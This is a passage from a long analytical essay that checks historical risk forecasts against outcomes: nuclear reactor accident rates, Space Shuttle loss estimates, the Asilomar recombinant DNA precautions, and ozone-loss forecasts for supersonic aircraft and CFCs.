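The Fukushima meltdowns were not independent, so this formula should count them as one accident, for a total of three. The observed rate is then about 1 in 6,700 reactor-years, three times the study's central estimate but well within its upper bound. Under the scoring rule for ranges, the forecast was about right, although its upper bound was six times its central estimate. The years since Fukushima without another accident have brought the observed rate closer to the central estimate. At 15,000 reactor-years, the central estimate implied only a 4% chance of three or more accidents.

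According to Sornette and colleagues, later estimates for individual plants mostly lie between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The accident record is compatible with a worldwide average of 1 in 10,000 but hardly with 1 in 100,000. Forecasts of large radioactive releases were less accurate. Even at 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the high end of the usual range, the expected number of such releases is 0.2. There have been two, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the chance of at least two at that rate is under 2%.

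These are treated forecasts, since the industry acted on them. For example, plant owners fixed the valve fault that contributed most to the study's core melt estimate for pressurized water reactors. But such precautions cannot explain why accidents were more frequent than forecast.

### Do the accidents belong in one count?

The main defence of the estimates is that the worldwide record mixes very different reactors. Rasmussen's team assessed water-cooled reactors in the United States, whereas Chernobyl was a Soviet graphite-moderated design. American plants have had one core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the expected number over that period is 0.25 and the chance of at least one is 22%, so the American record is consistent with the forecast. Fukushima is harder to exclude because its reactors were of American design, though they stood on a coast exposed to tsunamis.

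Reactors have also improved. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, describe how Three Mile Island led to full-scale control room simulators and risk models for individual plants, and how Fukushima encouraged designs that can cool the core for long periods without mains or generator power. Some experts conclude that reactor risk is unknowable, because each accident leads to changes in the remaining reactors. The same objection applies to claims that the risk is known to be tiny.

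Science Applications, Inc. defended the study in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, arguing that its core melt figure was at most four times too low and most likely 12 times too high. *WASH-1400*, a 1981 paper in *Nuclear Technology*, also defended the study, using operating experience to argue that the figure could not be an underestimate. A twelvefold overestimate would put the true rate below 1 in 100,000, which the worldwide record makes very unlikely. The record so far is consistent with the figure being at most four times too low.

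Because meltdowns are rare, critics have also counted smaller accidents. Sornette and colleagues used 99 events that had killed someone or cost more than $50,000, and found that events costing over $1 billion were about 100 times as frequent as the Reactor Safety Study's damage curve implied. Part of this gap comes from comparing different costs. Their database includes lost production and damage at the plant itself, while the Reactor Safety Study covered mainly the cost of contamination and relocation outside the plant.

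Wheatley and colleagues extended the list to 174 accidents, including some at mines and fuel factories. Events costing at least $20 million became less frequent per reactor from the 1970s on, and the rate dropped sharply after Chernobyl. The typical accident also became cheaper after Three Mile Island, but the costliest accidents made up a larger share of the total damage, and Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of it. Safety measures seem to have prevented many small accidents but done less to keep serious ones from getting worse. In 2015 the researchers estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years. None has occurred, which is only weak evidence against their estimate.

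*Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?* (Wortman, Kee and Kannan, 2021) argues on mathematical grounds that core damage frequency is biased low and unfit for regulation. Analysts usually multiply the rate of dangerous faults by the average share of time that the protections are out of order. This underestimates the accident rate if faults are more common when the protections are down. For example, if maintenance disables a backup system 2% of the time and faults are five times as frequent during maintenance, the true accident rate is nearly five times the calculated one. The bias could run the other way at a plant that postpones risky work whenever a backup is down, so its size and direction need evidence from real plants.

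### Deaths after a reactor accident

Rasmussen's team forecast how often cores would melt separately from how many people a melt would kill. Its forecast of early deaths among the public was about right. The team expected a typical core melt to cause no early deaths outside the plant, and about one in 150 to cause ten or more. Three Mile Island fits this forecast, and so far Fukushima does too, as radiation there caused no early deaths. About 30 people died within months of the Chernobyl explosion, but they were plant workers and firefighters, and the study did not cover that type of reactor.

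Predictions of cancer deaths cannot be checked in the same way. The NRC study predicted that a severe accident with a chance of one in a million per reactor-year would cause 170 extra cancer deaths a year among ten million people, who would normally have 17,000, and doctors could not detect such an increase. Lewis and colleagues thought the cancer estimates might be too low by a factor of five, and at most ten. A group of United Nations agencies projected in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to radiation from Chernobyl would eventually die from it, but that figure also comes from a model, not a count of deaths.

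Rasmussen's team treated evacuation as a way to save lives and as a financial cost, but overlooked the deaths it could cause. Japanese authorities attribute more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture, mostly of elderly people, to the hardships of evacuation and disrupted care. The study's forecast of early radiation deaths was sound, but its omission of evacuation deaths was a missed alarm.

### The Space Shuttle

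NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two vehicles with their crews, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose one.

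| Forecast | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, 1 in 100,000 | 0.00135 | About 1 in a million |
| Engineers, 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 39% |

The observed rate was 1 in 68. The managers' figure was too low by a factor of about 1,500, and the engineers' figure was about right.

Feynman collected these opinions after the *Challenger* accident, which might have made the engineers more pessimistic, so the 110 later flights are a better test. At the engineers' rate, 1.1 losses would be expected in those flights, and there was one. Evidence from before the accident also supported the engineers' figure. A safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets and that special care might bring the risk below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied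 that on a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0".

Even the engineers may have underestimated the risk of the early Shuttle. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin et al., NASA, 2011) uses three decades of flight experience to estimate that the risk was roughly 1 in 10 per flight at first and about 1 in 90 by the end of the programme. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not yet recognised the main dangers, and the large improvements came after the two accidents. A risk of 1 in 10 implies two or three losses in 25 flights on average, but there is still about a 27% chance of one or none. By this estimate, the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was too low by a factor of ten for the Shuttle of 1986, and it looks accurate partly because later repairs reduced the risk.

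### Why the estimates were too low

Several of these accidents involved failures with a common cause. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama burned through cables serving supposedly separate safety systems. Seven of the reactor's eleven relief valves failed early, and the other four stopped working after five and a half hours, when their shared air supply ran out. Workers repaired the valves in time to save the core. At Fukushima the earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami then flooded backup generators serving several reactors. On *Challenger*, cold weather stiffened both the main rubber seal in a booster joint and its backup.

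The calculations omitted some causes of accidents or gave them too little weight. Rasmussen's team examined fires and earthquakes but decided they added little to overall risk. Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced on both points, 33 years before an earthquake and tsunami led to the Fukushima accident. Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of the total because they saw no convincing way to estimate its probability. Sornette and colleagues add that standard assessments consider one reactor at a time, count only unintentional errors and assume a good safety culture. At Chernobyl, by contrast, operators had deliberately disabled safety systems for a test.

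The Union of Concerned Scientists also criticises assessments for ignoring ageing and for assuming that the steel vessel around the core cannot break. The second criticism is not quite true of the 1975 study, whose team considered a burst vessel and judged it too unlikely to matter. Leaving out a way an accident could happen amounts to giving it a probability of zero, so omissions always lower the estimated total. Cautious assumptions elsewhere can offset them, but only by chance.

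Organisations also had reasons to prefer low numbers. The AEC kept one earlier accident study secret until someone leaked it in 1973, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*. Lewis and colleagues saw a "siege mentality" in part of the NRC's staff, who kept defending the control rod calculation long after critics had exposed its flaws. Yet the same reviewers found the Reactor Safety Study honest, and ordinary gaps in data and method are enough to explain a threefold error.

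NASA managers' estimate of the Shuttle's accident risk was too low by a factor of 1,500, although engineers in the same programme had a figure close to the truth. Feynman suggested that the managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep their funding, or may have sincerely believed the number, which would mean that they had almost no communication with their own engineers. He also noticed that managers treated past luck as evidence of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded a booster seal by a third of its radius. Because the seal had held, officials described this as a safety factor of three, even though the design did not allow for any erosion.

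## Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar precautions

In 1974, a group of American biologists warned about a new way of splicing genes. The technique had harmed nobody, and there were almost no experiments on its dangers. Reactor engineers had more evidence, since they could at least count failed pumps and valves.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes the usual method. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA called plasmids besides their main chromosome. Researchers cut a plasmid open with an enzyme, insert a piece of DNA from a fly, a frog or a person, and put the loop back into a bacterium, which copies the loop each time it divides. The inserted piece is usually one gene or less, under a thousandth of the bacterium's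 DNA.

### The 1974 letter and the pause

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, was preparing to put genes from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course that Mertz attended, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack and Cobb (2022) recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* that Pollack feared the experiment might cause cancer in people.

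There were grounds for concern. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, notes that some batches of polio vaccine had contained SV40 and that many recipients had antibodies to it. Many molecular biologists also had little training in handling germs. They worked with viruses on open benches and pipetted cultures by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection. Mertz and Berg abandoned the experiment.

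Three years later Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues (1974) published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids, and might thereby spread cancer or other diseases. The signatories also urged care, but no pause, in adding animal DNA to bacteria, because animal cells contain sequences resembling those of some tumour viruses. More generally, they worried that *E. coli* could pass new DNA to other bacteria and so spread it among people, animals and plants. They gave no probabilities and described the risk as "potential rather than demonstrated".

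According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed the pause. It ended in February 1975, when about 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards.

In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) proposed four levels of containment to match the estimated risk of each experiment. They wanted to postpone some experiments, including those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. They expected to revise the safeguards and said that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they then suspected.

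### The guidelines and their relaxation

In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned these proposals into detailed guidelines for the laboratories it paid for. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest to one of four levels of physical containment:

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| P1 | Good ordinary practice, as in a hospital microbiology laboratory |
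| P2 | No public access, and safety cabinets for some operations |
| P3 | Air pressure kept low so that air flows into the laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets with glove ports, air locks, showers and decontaminated air |

The guidelines also required biological containment, the use of microbes that would survive poorly outside a laboratory. The lowest level allowed *E. coli* K-12, a strain that laboratories had used for decades. Higher levels required versions of K-12 with further weaknesses, such as sensitivity to sunlight or dependence on nutrients scarce in nature.

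In December 1978 the NIH lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted some altogether. It then changed the rules about every three months. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reports that a revision in January 1980 relaxed the requirements for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, which about 80% of studies used. According to *Impacts of Applied Genetics*, a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, by early 1981 about 85% of permitted experiments could be done at the lowest containment levels, and about 97% no longer needed federal registration or review.

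### Why the estimated risk fell

The Office of Technology Assessment divided an accident into steps, much as reactor engineers do. A dangerous gene has to enter a microbe by mistake, the microbe has to escape and establish itself somewhere, and it has to produce something that causes disease. Because all of these steps have to happen, strong evidence that any one of them is nearly impossible is enough to show that the whole accident is very unlikely.

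Much of the early reassurance came from research on whether K-12 could establish itself in people. In June 1977, 45 specialists in infectious disease and microbiology met in Falmouth, Massachusetts. They concluded that K-12 does not thrive in the human gut, and that the permitted type of plasmid had not been shown to spread from it to other gut *E. coli*. Researchers had also used older genetic methods to give K-12 known virulence factors, and this had not made it harmful.

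Other discoveries made the last step seem less likely. Genes from animals and plants turned out to have a different structure from bacterial genes, so a bacterium that picked one up by chance would probably not make a working protein from it.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at the NIH, led the most direct test of the cancer concern. They chose polyoma, a mouse virus that was also the most infective tumour virus known for hamsters. A few molecules of its DNA can cause tumours when injected directly. Their team put polyoma DNA into K-12 and gave the bacteria to animals by mouth and by injection. Time's *Doomsday* (1977) described plans to run "worst case" tumour virus tests in a high-containment trailer while the NIH converted former germ-warfare laboratories at Fort Detrick, Maryland, into similar facilities.

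The Office of Technology Assessment reports that the bacteria carrying polyoma DNA caused no tumours. Some combinations of plasmid and viral DNA caused infections, but only as free DNA outside bacteria. Most specialists concluded that other tumour viruses would also be harmless inside *E. coli*. Others thought polyoma might be unusual and suggested testing several more viruses.

Susan Wright, a historian of science, made a more serious criticism, based on the transcript of a meeting where scientists planned the tests. According to the environmental scientist Donella Meadows, who summarises Wright's reading, the scientists preferred weakened bacteria to known pathogens partly for political reasons. "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology," one of them said. Meadows also writes that the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumours, which contradicts the Office of Technology Assessment's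 account. Even if the Office's account is right, because the experiment used weakened bacteria, it is good evidence about K-12, which most laboratories used, but weak evidence about a hardier microbe.

Newspapers had also raised the fear that escaped *E. coli* making human insulin could upset people's hormones. Scientists at a 1980 workshop calculated the worst case. They assumed that the engineered bacteria replaced all the *E. coli* in a person's gut and devoted 30% of their protein production to an insulin precursor, all of which reached the blood. That would amount to 0.6 units of insulin a day, about 2% of the 25 to 30 units that the body makes. A similar calculation for interferon, an antiviral protein, was less reassuring. Bacteria could release about 70 micrograms, as much as the maximum daily dose in cancer treatment at the time, and nobody knew the long-term effects.

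### Scoring the concerns

The signatories wrote mostly about what "might" happen, which makes their letter hard to score strictly. But they considered the risks serious enough to stop or slow work, so each concern can count as a warning.

| Concern in 1974 | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria carrying tumour virus DNA spread cancer | Polyoma DNA in K-12 caused no tumours | Overshot |
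| Animal DNA in bacteria releases hidden tumour viruses | Bacteria rarely make working proteins from animal genes by accident | Overshot |
| *E. coli* spreads new DNA widely, with unpredictable effects | K-12 does not thrive in the gut | Overshot for K-12, too vague to score for other microbes |
| New toxin or resistance genes make bacteria more dangerous | The guidelines prohibited the riskiest of these experiments | Cannot be scored (treated) |

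Containment cannot explain the absence of harm in the first three rows, because most work moved to ordinary laboratories as the rules loosened. By 1983 scientists in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones, and Talbot wrote that no actual hazard had come to light. An epidemic would have been noticed, but a slight rise in cancer among laboratory workers could have been missed, because the guidelines let each institution decide whether to monitor staff health.

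The last concern was better founded. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment still found agreement that scientists should not transfer genes for known toxins into bacteria. The NIH's advisory committee also rejected at least one dangerous proposal. The applicant had failed to mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent nerve poison, but a committee member recognised the species.

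### Was the alarm worth its cost?

Several of the people who raised the alarm later regretted it. By the late 1970s, some who had signed the letter were calling their earlier fears exaggerated and opposing new laws. James Watson, who had signed it, told Web of Stories that "we wanted to seem like good guys" and that the mood at Asilomar had annoyed him. In 1980 and 1981, some of the meeting's organisers supported proposals to make the remaining rules voluntary.

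The precautions delayed research. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) reports that by June 1971 Mertz had isolated a plasmid and shown that its DNA could go back into *E. coli*, two years before other researchers published the first successful gene cloning. Later, two European groups gained about a year's lead on American laboratories while US rules prohibited cloning the hepatitis B virus. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT for months. In 1980 the NIH spent about $500,000 administering the guidelines, and more than 1,000 people across the country spent some of their time on them.

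The rules also slowed the research that could have shown they were unnecessary. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during the controversy, wrote in a memoir that the Asilomar restrictions "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH's advisory committee, defends the precautions in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. Scientists in 1973 or 1975 had no firm basis for estimating the harm, and laboratory infections were a known danger. Walters thinks Asilomar and the committee delayed the research by two or three years at most, and that openness about the risks won public trust. Pollack and Cobb likewise credit the debate with leading to measures that allow scientists to use the technique safely.

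Walters helped to run the system, and the estimate of the delay is a judgement rather than a measurement. The case for the original pause is still strong, because the pause lasted about seven months and ended on schedule, and the case for it does not depend on the feared harm being likely. The case for the 1976 guidelines is weaker because they were harder to undo. Walters concedes that they lacked a clear procedure for revision, so proposals to relax them could look like violations. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, an Asilomar organiser, was complaining that the rules were still not loosening fast enough.

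### Weapons and gene therapy

The organisers of Asilomar focused on laboratory accidents. They left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda, and both later led to serious hazards.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Its scientists used genetic engineering to make anthrax and plague bacteria resistant to antibiotics, the kind of experiment that the 1974 letter had asked researchers to postpone. These strains are not known to have killed anyone, but the programme created a danger that containment rules for civilian laboratories could not address. In 1976, the US Department of Defense reserved the right to depart from the guidelines for national security, though it had no recombinant DNA projects at the time and later dropped the exception.

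Gene therapy harmed patients directly. Jesse Gelsinger, a relatively healthy volunteer with an inherited liver disorder, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. In trials that started around the same time in Paris and London, doctors used a modified mouse virus to carry a healthy gene into the blood-forming cells of 20 boys born without a working immune system. Most gained working immunity, but five developed leukaemia after the virus inserted itself near genes that can drive cancer, and one of the five died.

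Gene therapy researchers had known that this could happen but had thought it very unlikely. The leukaemias therefore count as their missed alarm, not as a failed reassurance from Asilomar, whose participants never assessed the treatment. Berg and colleagues had warned in 1975 that large-scale uses in medicine, industry and agriculture might cause serious problems later. A 1988 congressional report took up this issue for field tests of engineered organisms.

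### The 2025 meeting and mirror bacteria

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the conference's fiftieth anniversary. The agenda now included biological weapons, artificial intelligence, synthetic cells and organisms designed for release. Groups of participants issued separate appeals, including one against creating mirror-image life, rather than trying to agree on a single set of rules as the 1975 participants had.

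Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known organisms use left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating such cells, warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. The viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack them either. The scientists thought that building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and argued that nobody should try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

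We cannot yet tell whether the warning about mirror bacteria is correct, and we may never be able to. Rowe and Martin could test a feared hazard of recombinant DNA by putting a tumour virus into a weakened bacterium and seeing whether animals fell ill. Researchers can test how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules, but a full test would require making the mirror bacteria themselves. If everyone heeds the warning, no one will make them, and the forecast will never be fully tested.

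## Ozone loss from supersonic aircraft and CFCs

Like the warning about mirror bacteria, a 1971 warning that supersonic airliners could damage the ozone layer remains untested, because airlines never flew them in large numbers. In 1974, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could also damage the ozone layer. They were right, although official estimates of the damage were falling just before scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985.

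Both warnings concerned ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and cataracts.

### How traces of pollution destroy ozone

Ultraviolet light makes ozone by splitting ordinary oxygen molecules, and natural nitrogen oxides destroy much of it. Nitric oxide (NO) acts as a catalyst, meaning that it speeds up a reaction without being used up, and chlorine (Cl) works the same way. With X standing for either one:

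- X + O₃ → XO + O₂
- XO + O → X + O₂

The first step destroys an ozone molecule. The second removes a free oxygen atom that could have formed another, and releases X to start again. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. According to Johnston's *Pollution of the Stratosphere* (2009 online edition), such catalysts can be very active even at one part catalyst to 10,000 parts ozone.

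The catalysts also react with each other and with other gases. For example, nitrogen dioxide and chlorine monoxide combine into chlorine nitrate, which does not attack ozone. A forecast therefore depends on the rates of many reactions. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that there were at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 more that need light, and that chemists had only recently measured most of the rates accurately.

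### The supersonic fleet

Around 1970 the US government was paying for two prototype supersonic airliners, and manufacturers hoped to sell 500 to 800. *The Atmospheric Effects of Stratospheric Aircraft* (Johnston, Prather and Watson, 1991) describes a meeting of experts that a government advisory board held in Boulder, Colorado, in March 1971. The main concern about ozone was water vapour in the exhaust, which a 1970 paper had estimated would destroy about 3% of the world's ozone. The experts rejected by a large margin a motion that the effect of nitrogen oxides "may not be neglected".

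Harold Johnston, a chemist at the University of California, Berkeley, then calculated the effect. He assumed 500 aircraft cruising at 20 kilometres and burning 77 million tonnes of fuel a year. Engineers at General Electric expected 42 grams of nitric oxide per kilogram of fuel, but Johnston used about a third of that. Nobody could yet calculate how the exhaust would spread, so he tried six depths for the polluted layer, from 1 to 16 kilometres, and assumed that the nitrogen oxides would stay in the stratosphere for two years.

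Johnston put the calculated ozone loss at 13%, give or take 10 percentage points. Under busy flight routes, where exhaust might be ten times as concentrated, the loss could reach 50%. Replying to the Boulder meeting in its own words, he wrote in *Catalytic Reduction of Stratospheric Ozone by Nitrogen Oxides* that the effect was very large and could not "be neglected".

By then Congress had voted to stop funding the prototypes, after a debate mostly about cost, national priorities and sonic booms. Johnston's forecast therefore did not cause the cancellation. The only supersonic airliners still flying in 1991 were 13 Concordes, too few to affect the world's ozone.

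Congress ordered a study of the problem, the Climatic Impact Assessment Program, which the Department of Transportation ran from 1972 to 1975. Its researchers made the first measurements of several stratospheric gases and confirmed that nitrogen oxides play a large part in the natural ozone balance. By 1974, models from eight research groups agreed closely on how much ozone a given increase in nitrogen oxides would destroy.

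The agreement ended after chemists found in 1977 that nitric oxide reacts with the hydroperoxyl radical (HO₂) much faster than they had thought. The reaction helps form ozone in the lower stratosphere, so the new rate made aircraft exhaust look far less harmful. In a 1978 NASA assessment, Poppoff, Whitten and colleagues calculated that 100 supersonic aircraft would increase total ozone by 0.03% to 0.12%, and concluded that realistic fleets were no cause for concern.

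By 1989, after further changes to the measured rates, a model at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory again showed a large fleet destroying about 15% of the world's ozone. The similarity to Johnston's 13% is partly coincidental, because the new calculation assumed more than twice as much nitric oxide per kilogram of fuel. It also left out reactions on particles, which could have made the loss larger or smaller.

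In *Stratospheric Aircraft*, Johnston later made a simpler argument that needed no model. He pointed out that a commercially viable fleet with 1990 engines would emit more nitrogen oxides than the stratosphere receives naturally. This is a good reason to expect some effect, but it does not show how large the effect would be. The 1971 forecast cannot be judged right or wrong. The experts at Boulder were wrong to dismiss nitrogen oxides, but their vote was not a missed alarm, because no harm followed.

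### Five estimates for CFCs

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and plastic foams because these gases are stable and not very toxic. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that this stability made them dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. According to "The Hole Story" (1992), an article in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, the two chemists predicted that growing CFC levels could destroy 7% to 13% of stratospheric ozone over the next century.

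The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, then published four estimates of the eventual loss if emissions continued:

| Year | Source | Forecast ozone loss | Main change in the chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland | 7–13% within a century | First application of the chlorine cycle to CFCs |
| 1976 | Research Council | 7.5% | Chlorine nitrate added, which locks up some of the chlorine |
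| 1979 | Research Council | 16.5% | Faster reaction of nitric oxide with HO₂, which makes more hydroxyl (OH), and hydroxyl frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride |
| 1982 | Research Council | 5–9% | Faster removal of hydroxyl, which leaves more chlorine locked up |
| 1984 | Research Council | 2–4% | Further corrections to reaction rates |

The measurement that made supersonic aircraft look nearly harmless also helped double the estimate of ozone loss from CFCs. The 1979 panel expected half of the 16.5% loss to occur within 30 years. Five years later, the estimate had fallen by a factor of four to eight. None of these revisions came from observed changes in damage to the ozone layer.

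Some people had doubted the figures from the beginning. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) noted that a British government report called the significance of such estimates doubtful because scientists understood so little about ozone loss. The United States had nevertheless banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Rowland told the Los Angeles Times that when the estimates fell, the CFC industry "jumped all over those low numbers" to justify further production.

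Michael Prather and two colleagues at Harvard were not reassured. In 1984 they warned in the journal *Nature* that chlorine would become much more destructive to ozone once its concentration roughly equaled that of reactive nitrogen. They calculated that ozone loss could exceed 15% by the middle of the 21st century if CFC emissions grew by 3% a year.

### The Antarctic ozone hole

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%. The loss was so unexpected that they had at first suspected a faulty instrument and delayed publication. Satellite readings later showed that the ozone hole covered an area about the size of the continental United States. No model had predicted anything like it, though a seasonal loss in one region can't be compared directly with the 2–4% loss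 forecast for the whole world.

The Antarctic ozone hole was caused by reactions that the models had left out. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air over the continent, and the air becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form in the normally cloudless stratosphere. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which hold most of the chlorine in forms that do not destroy ozone, react with each other on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy most of the ozone in the cloud layer within weeks. Adding chlorine nitrate to the models in 1976 had lowered the forecast loss, but without the cloud reactions, the models did not show how quickly its chlorine could be released over Antarctica.

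Modellers had included only reactions between gases. Stratospheric clouds were rare and confined to the poles, and chemists had few measurements of reactions on ice. In the laboratory, they usually regarded reactions on surfaces, such as the walls of their glass vessels, as a nuisance to eliminate. Many forecasts also came from one-dimensional models, which represent the whole atmosphere as a single average column of air, so they cannot show a hole over one continent.

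An appendix to the Research Council's 1982 report had criticised researchers for concentrating on the total amount of ozone and neglecting possible shifts between altitudes and latitudes. The appendix dealt with effects on climate and did not predict a hole, but following its advice would have drawn more attention to regional changes.

NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978. Its software marked values below 180 Dobson units as probable errors but kept them, contrary to a popular story that it threw them away. (A Dobson unit measures the ozone overhead, and 100 units would make a layer one millimetre thick at ground level.) NASA scientists noticed the marked values in 1984, but a ground instrument at the South Pole wrongly showed normal ozone. They were still checking the data when the British paper appeared in 1985, and they presented maps of the hole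 that August.

The Antarctic ozone hole counts as a missed alarm, even though Molina and Rowland's general warning about CFCs was correct. Experts had correctly identified the chemicals and the catalyst, but had overlooked where and how the worst loss would occur.

The 1984 estimate was also too low for the rest of the world. According to a later international assessment, reproduced by GDRC, an online research library, losses would peak within several years at about 5% in southern mid-latitudes, and at about 6% in winter and spring and 3% in summer and autumn in northern mid-latitudes. Ozone over the tropics changed little, so the global average loss was smaller and close to the 1984 estimate of 2–4%. But the Research Council had forecast that loss as the eventual result of many decades of steady emissions, and ozone had fallen about that much by the 1990s, even though governments were already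 cutting CFC production.

Even with the particle reactions added, the models reproduced most of the summer ozone loss in northern mid-latitudes between 1980 and 1990, but only about half of the winter loss.

### The Montreal Protocol and the world without it

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs and related chemicals, on 16 September 1987. They acted before scientists had settled whether chlorine caused the ozone hole, while research flights were still gathering the decisive evidence. The original treaty would only have halved CFC production by the end of the century, but later amendments turned the cuts into a near-total ban. By November 2026, countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty.

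The CFC estimates are therefore treated forecasts. The high ones, such as the 16.5% of 1979, cannot be checked against what happened, because the emissions they assumed did not continue. Models can still estimate what the treaty prevented. Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA did this in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), using a model that included the particle reactions and assuming that CFC production grew by 3% a year. In their model, the world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Severe polar losses lasted all year instead of only in spring, and ozone in the lower tropical stratosphere collapsed in the 2050s. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

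These losses are far larger than any of the Research Council's estimates, but the Council did not assume that emissions would keep growing, so the gap does not measure the error in its chemistry. The 2065 figure also assumes that nobody would have acted for eight decades while the damage became obvious. Even without a treaty, some countries would probably have restricted CFCs on their own, as the United States had already begun to do.

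A shorter projection needs fewer such assumptions. In 2015 Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues published *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, which used the actual weather of recent years. They calculated that without the treaty the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and that a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in the unusually cold spring of 2011. The same model can be checked against observed ozone levels, so this is good evidence that the treaty had already prevented serious damage.

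### The ozone layer in 2026

CFCs survive in the atmosphere for decades, so the ozone layer is recovering slowly. According to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, a report from the UN's weather agency (WMO), ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared. Under the projections in the 2022 international assessment, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026.

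The hole's size in a single year is a poor measure of progress. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles. NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong polar vortex. Newman estimates that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at the peak level they reached in the year 2000.

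The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that negotiators expected production of these feedstocks to decline and only 0.5% to escape. That expectation now looks mistaken, because emissions have risen. *Repair delayed* (2026), an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, reports research suggesting that feedstock emissions and spacecraft debris could together delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

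## Reports of the US Office of Technology Assessment

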